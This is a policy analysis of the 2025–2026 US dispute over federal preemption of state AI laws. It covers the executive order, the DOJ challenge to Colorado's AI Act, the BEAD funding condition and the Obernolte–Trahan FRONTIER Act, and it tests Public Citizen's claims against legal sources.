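Bullock had already identified two problems with this argument in December 2025. Colorado prohibited only discrimination that was unlawful, and nothing in its law appeared to require a false output. An inaccurate output also need not deceive anyone if the company explains what it has done. According to the National Law Review, the FTC accepts that companies can shape customers' expectations through truthful disclosures if they are clear and prominent. A company could therefore comply with both Colorado's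 law and federal law if disclosing the adjustment prevents customers from being deceived.

Two digital rights groups raised related objections in the public comments. EPIC (2026) said the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law could be a deceptive practice. EFF (2026) argued that the proposal exceeded the FTC's authority and violated the First Amendment by having the agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough.

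The statement was due in March but came out almost four months late. By then, Colorado had repealed the law that the statement used as its example, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A policy statement generally cannot preempt a state law by itself, but a company that wanted to avoid complying with one could cite the statement in court.

### Branch, Weissman and the organization's own analysis

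When reports of the order first appeared in November, Weissman and Branch objected to it on political grounds. In Public Citizen's *Expected Trump AI Executive Order Does the Bidding of Big Tech*, Weissman said it was "almost unfathomable" to block state regulation when there were no meaningful federal standards. Branch said the Senate had already rejected preemption by 99 to 1, and called the order a "blatant and disgusting circumvention of our democracy." The vote does not settle whether the order is legal, because the president's existing authority stays the same when Congress declines to pass a preemption law.

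In his testimony on 10 December, Branch wrote that the draft order, if the president signed it, would be an "unprecedented, reckless and illegal misuse of executive power." He said its purpose was to "extinguish" the laws that states had passed to protect children, consumers and civil rights. He also said it would use federal litigation to achieve "nationwide invalidation of state AI protections," and cited Public Citizen's legal analysis in support.

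The analysis does not support a claim that strong. Public Citizen had found that the draft invalidated nothing and that the Task Force would use powers the Justice Department already had. It expected legal challenges mainly to later acts, such as a funding condition or an FCC rule, and did not call the order as a whole illegal. Branch's sentence is defensible as a description of what the White House wanted, since Public Citizen also wrote that the draft pursued "outcomes that Congress has not authorized through statute." But it is wrong about what the order could do, because an order can't void a statute and a lawsuit against one state's law does not invalidate another's.

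Weissman was closer to the analysis on the day of the signing. In Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies' Christmas Wish*, he called the order "mostly bluster" and said, "The President cannot unilaterally preempt state law." He told states to keep regulating and expected the order to lose in court. Yet he also called it "a complete override" of federalist principles, and Public Citizen wrote in the same press release that it "threatens to nullify dozens of laws," which are both hard to reconcile with "mostly bluster."

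The three positions are consistent if the order is understood as a threat. Branch described what the White House was trying to achieve, Public Citizen's lawyers described its limited means of doing so, and Weissman concluded that states should not give in. His advice matters because a threat can work without a court victory. A governor who thinks the BEAD condition is illegal might still veto an AI bill to avoid years of litigation over broadband money.

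### Colorado

The Justice Department announced the Task Force in January 2026. It intervened against a state AI law for the first time on 24 April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado earlier that month over the law the order criticized, which was due to take effect on 30 June.

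The Justice Department claimed that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which limits discrimination by government. It argued that the law pushed companies to discriminate by requiring them to prevent unintentional differences between groups, such as races or sexes, and that it exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity. The department did not make the interstate commerce argument, but xAI did in its own case, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Neither Public Citizen nor Bullock had discussed equal protection, although the order let the Task Force use any ground the Attorney General thought valid.

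Three days later a magistrate judge put the case on hold. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) told xAI to seek a preliminary injunction within 28 days after rules under the law or its replacement are finally adopted. Colorado will not penalize violations before the court rules on that request or for 14 days afterward, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, so the order does not mean the court found the law invalid.

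Colorado legislators then introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, and by 14 May it had replaced the state's AI Act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027. It resembles a state working group's proposal for a much narrower law based on transparency and notice, as Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* explains. Such a law probably gives the Justice Department less to challenge on equal protection grounds.

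The White House could reasonably count this as a success, but how much the order contributed is unclear. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), attributed the replacement effort partly to outside pressure. The working group had published its proposal on 17 March, before xAI sued. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law but disliked it so much that he supported federal preemption to get rid of it. Bullock had correctly predicted that an attack on this law might meet little resistance within Colorado.

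The suit was still open and enforcement still suspended in October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). As of early December, no court was known to have struck down a state AI law at the Justice Department's request. Neither Branch's "nationwide invalidation" nor the defeat in court that Weissman predicted has happened, and Public Citizen is not known to have sued over the order.

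States did better when judges ruled on requests from xAI alone. Cooper and colleagues note that xAI failed to get an injunction against AB 2013, another California AI law. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on technology that creates fake nude images of people. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed. That case concerned free speech, so it provides little evidence about the order's theories.

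### The broadband condition, and whether states were deterred

The administration has not yet put the BEAD condition into effect. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, had until 11 March 2026 to issue its guidance. It postponed the rules for spending the money and the decision on which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June, members of Congress called the delay unlawful in a letter from the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026).

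On 3 September NTIA announced that it would first spend some of the remaining $21 billion to connect homes and businesses the program had missed. One estimate in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) put the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for the administration to use as leverage. The new round could take about nine months. At the end of September a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for guidance on the rest of the money, as Keith reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

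This delay explains why nobody has tested Public Citizen's prediction that states would sue over the condition. It has also weakened the threat, because every state is waiting for its non-deployment money, whatever its AI laws, and a state sees no visible benefit from repealing one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also told senators in February that states would keep the funds, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. The FCC's deadline is also uncertain, because its 90 days start only when Commerce publishes the list of onerous laws.

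Some states continued to regulate AI. Minnesota passed its ban in 2026, California enacted another AI law, and Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their states' laws on unfair and deceptive practices, as Zweifel-Keegan reported in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. Those suits rely on general consumer laws, which are harder for the Task Force to challenge as AI regulation.

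That record supports Weissman's view of the order better than Branch's, but it comes largely from states that were in a position to fight the White House. Bullock expected the pressure to work mainly on politicians in Republican states, who have reason to avoid a conflict with the administration. Its effect on them would be hard to detect, because a legislator who decides not to introduce an AI bill leaves no vote or veto to count.

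## The federal bills of 2026 and the argument over state rules

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that the executive order had requested. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined preemption with federal rules for the most advanced AI models. They narrowed the preemption in July. In November, Trahan released a revision without Obernolte that would let stronger state laws stand.

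### The White House framework and Weissman's reply

The framework asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens," according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors preemption. That wording resembles the "undue or disproportionate burden" test in the failed Blackburn-Cruz compromise, and its effect would again depend largely on who decides which burdens are undue. The foundation welcomed the move to Congress because a lawsuit can challenge only one state law at a time.

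Weissman replied the same day in Public Citizen's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*. He called the framework "a hollow document" whose one binding provision "aims to preempt all state laws and rules dealing with AI." He said this would leave the country with no AI regulation except rules on nonconsensual intimate deepfakes, because there were no national rules to replace the state ones.

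"All" overstates the request the foundation quotes, and the executive order had told the White House advisers to exempt child safety laws from their proposal. "No regulation" leaves out general federal law, which already lets the FTC act against AI companies that deceive customers. Weissman made a stronger complaint about the exchange when he said the states would lose their laws while the framework added "no additional standards of consequence." He also conceded that the states "aren't keeping up with the risks," which Branch rarely says. Weissman predicted that the proposal would be "dead on arrival in Congress," and as of early December Congress had not passed it.

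### Branch's essay and the case for one national standard

Branch made a fuller argument that spring in an essay for InsideSources, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers. The essay was online by 9 April 2026, and Gulf Today reprinted it on 12 April as *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026). It was a counterpoint to an essay by Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank that favors preemption.

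Companies often say they cannot build 50 versions of a product for 50 states. Branch argued in *AI needs rules -- and states cannot be forced to wait* that they don't need to, because they build one version that meets the strictest major state's rules, often California's, and sell it everywhere. He said many firms did this after California passed its consumer privacy law.

Supporters of preemption describe the same behavior as the problem. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that a national company has to meet the most restrictive requirements of every state at once. On this view, California's legislators in effect write rules for people who cannot vote for them. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer urged Congress to stop "parochial AI mandates" from reaching beyond the states that pass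 them.

Branch calls the practice normal business, but that doesn't answer the objection about voters. A better reply is that Congress can override California whenever it agrees on a national rule, so voters elsewhere have a remedy. If Congress blocked California without agreeing on a rule, those voters would get no rule.

Following the strictest state's rule also works only if that rule covers what the other states require. Deadlines for reporting a serious AI safety incident meet that condition. California allows 15 days, while New York's law and a bill that Illinois passed in 2026 allow 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company that reports within 72 hours satisfies all three. But Illinois also requires an independent audit, and both Illinois and New York require filings about a developer's ownership, so a company that follows California's rules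 would still have more to do. These differences add to a company's work, although none forces it to break one state's law to obey another's.

Branch's essay names Nvidia, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which can all afford compliance teams. Reason, a libertarian magazine, accepts that large companies might absorb the cost of 50 sets of rules, but expects smaller labs and university research teams to bear a disproportionate burden. Branch does not discuss these smaller developers. States can reduce the burden by exempting them, and state laws on the most advanced models already apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, a scale few small labs could afford. But that threshold does not help small companies that sell hiring software or chatbots.

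The International Center for Law & Economics also cites a projection that the lack of a uniform privacy law costs the US economy $98 billion to $112 billion a year, and a study in which regulatory costs acted like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.4 percent. The first figure is awkward for Branch because he chose privacy as his success story. But it is a projection, and neither figure measures the cost of state AI laws.

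Branch wrote that there is "no serious evidence" that state regulation harms innovation, and pointed to record investment, data center construction and stock market valuations. States passed more than 180 AI-related laws in 2025, according to R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*. The industry boomed at the same time, which is a good answer to the claim that states are already crushing it.

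High valuations are a weak answer to a more modest claim. The share prices of the largest companies reflect worldwide sales and investors' guesses about future rules, including the chance that Congress will preempt state laws. Colorado repealed its best-known AI law before it took effect, so that law is unlikely to have slowed anyone much. Compliance costs might even raise the value of large companies by keeping smaller rivals out. High valuations are therefore compatible with the harm that Reason predicts, and they don't show whether state rules kept startups from being founded.

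Branch's side can still reply that anyone who wants to remove existing protections should first show the damage those protections do. Hemphill offers them some support in *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. He quotes Scott Babwah Brennan, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, as saying that regulatory uncertainty harms innovation more than complicated compliance does. Hemphill adds that Trump's executive order may create such uncertainty, because companies cannot tell which state laws the government will challenge. He prefers a federal law that lets states regulate in prescribed areas, so he doesn't fully agree with either side.

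Branch also argued that technology companies can't complain that state laws take them by surprise, because they "often draft the legislation with state legislators." His lobbying figures, such as the more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, concern Washington. His one state example was OpenAI's effort to steer a California measure on chatbots and teenagers. If the practice is as common as he says, it undermines his description of state regulation as the "only meaningful safeguard," since the companies would be helping to write the safeguard. The practice also does little for small firms, which are less likely to take part in the drafting.

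Steidler (2026) focused on rules for developing models, which he said would raise costs and cause delays unless Congress preempted them. Branch's essay did not distinguish those rules from rules on how people use AI. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June depended on that distinction.

### The June draft

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act came out on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated the use and deployment of AI, and general laws and common law remedies would have continued to apply. Insurance Journal (2026) noted that a state could not have required companies to test a model before releasing it.

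Branch called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. His main objections were that states would lose their authority while Congress promised safeguards "eventually," and that the bill did not address a long list of harms but would take away the states' tools for dealing with them.

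The table compares his list with the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft and the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis. The table's last column includes laws that the draft might have preempted, depending on how courts distinguished development from deployment.

| Harm on Branch's list | Federal measures in the draft | State laws at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, including in housing and employment | None | Requirements that developers assess or document risks before release |
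| Consumer fraud | Higher penalties for using AI in mail, wire and bank fraud, or to impersonate officials | Probably none, since fraud laws are general |
| AI companions and youth mental health | None | Rules on how developers train, test or design a chatbot's model |
| Deepfakes | Support for tools that detect synthetic content | Part of California's SB 942, on watermarks |
| Market concentration | None that limits it | Probably none, since antitrust laws are general |

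Branch was therefore right that the draft did little about most of these harms, but wrong about fraud. He was also mostly wrong that Congress was taking away the states' tools. Under the draft, states could still have punished employers for using discriminatory hiring systems or restricted how companies offer companion chatbots to children. In May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) had warned that preemption could threaten a Massachusetts law against deepfake revenge porn. The June draft would almost certainly have left that law alone, because the law concerns what people do with images, not how companies develop models.

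The watermark provision supports Branch's argument best, though he did not mention it. Trahan's office itself said the draft would preempt part of SB 942, along with AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Chatbot laws are harder to judge because a state might try to protect users by regulating development, for example by requiring a company to train its model not to encourage self-harm. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum also questioned where the line between development and deployment would fall.

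Branch's objection about timing leaves out much of what the draft would have required. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would have had to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Violations could have cost them $1 million a day. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers and required the largest developers to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department within a year of enactment.

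Branch had a point about the audits, because the licensing system did not yet exist. But he was wrong to suggest that the federal safeguards depended on a divided Congress agreeing again later. The bill would enact the preemption and the developers' duties together, and the Commerce Department would set up the licensing.

The states would still have lost some of their own rules in the exchange. New York would have lost its 72-hour deadline and its ownership filings, and California its requirement that developers offer employees an anonymous internal way to report dangers. The draft was a ceiling on these points, as Branch's allies said, but it was stricter than the state laws on others. For example, its definition of a critical safety incident did not require that anyone had been harmed.

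Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor, which does not match the claim that "Big Tech is celebrating." On 18 June Public Citizen joined more than 130 organizations in a letter against the draft. Demand Progress, which organized the letter, called the bill a federal ban on state regulation of AI, but that description ignores the exception for use and deployment. LawAI was more precise. It said that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step."

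### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The bill went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan said it would protect the public while giving the largest developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

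The new preemption clause covered only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, but it also names existing laws in California and New York as targets, which leaves some doubt about whether those states could have kept enforcing them. The bill expressly preserved laws protecting minors, general laws, and rules for people and companies that use AI, so most of the state laws that Branch had worried about in June would have been safe.

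The bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Companies that disobeyed could face fines of $10 million per violation per day.

Several experts and advocates changed their view. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

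Branch's complaint about timing fits this version better than the one he was criticizing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. The bill gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the main rules but created that official's office in a single line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes. Even AVERI, an AI auditing institute that praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

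The July bill also dropped the three-year limit, so although it would have preempted fewer laws than the June draft, its preemption would have been permanent. A time limit matters to anyone who doubts that Congress will keep its rules up to date, and that doubt is Branch's main reason for wanting a floor.

### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on 4 December that neither the revision nor two other new proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would preempt stronger state laws. They called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

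Neither Branch nor Public Citizen is known to have commented on the FRONTIER Act or its revision. Since May 2025, Branch has asked for strong, enforceable national protections that states can exceed. The revision would let states do that, so California could keep a stricter safety law and pass another.

The national protections are further from what Branch asked for. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with "no binding federal safety standards," although it would let the government block dangerous models. Branch had also asked for minimum consumer rights, but the FRONTIER Act was written for catastrophic risks from a handful of developers. A rule against models helping to build biological weapons would not help a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system. States could protect that applicant under the revision, as they could have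 under the July bill.

Trahan may have lost Republican support by giving up preemption. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking. LawAI had described the June draft as a compromise in which Obernolte, a longtime supporter of preemption, accepted substantial federal rules, and the revision removes much of what he got in return. One Republican, Representative Celeste Maloy, supports the SAFE AI Act without preemption of stronger state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could help a bill that sets a federal minimum, but Trump could veto it.
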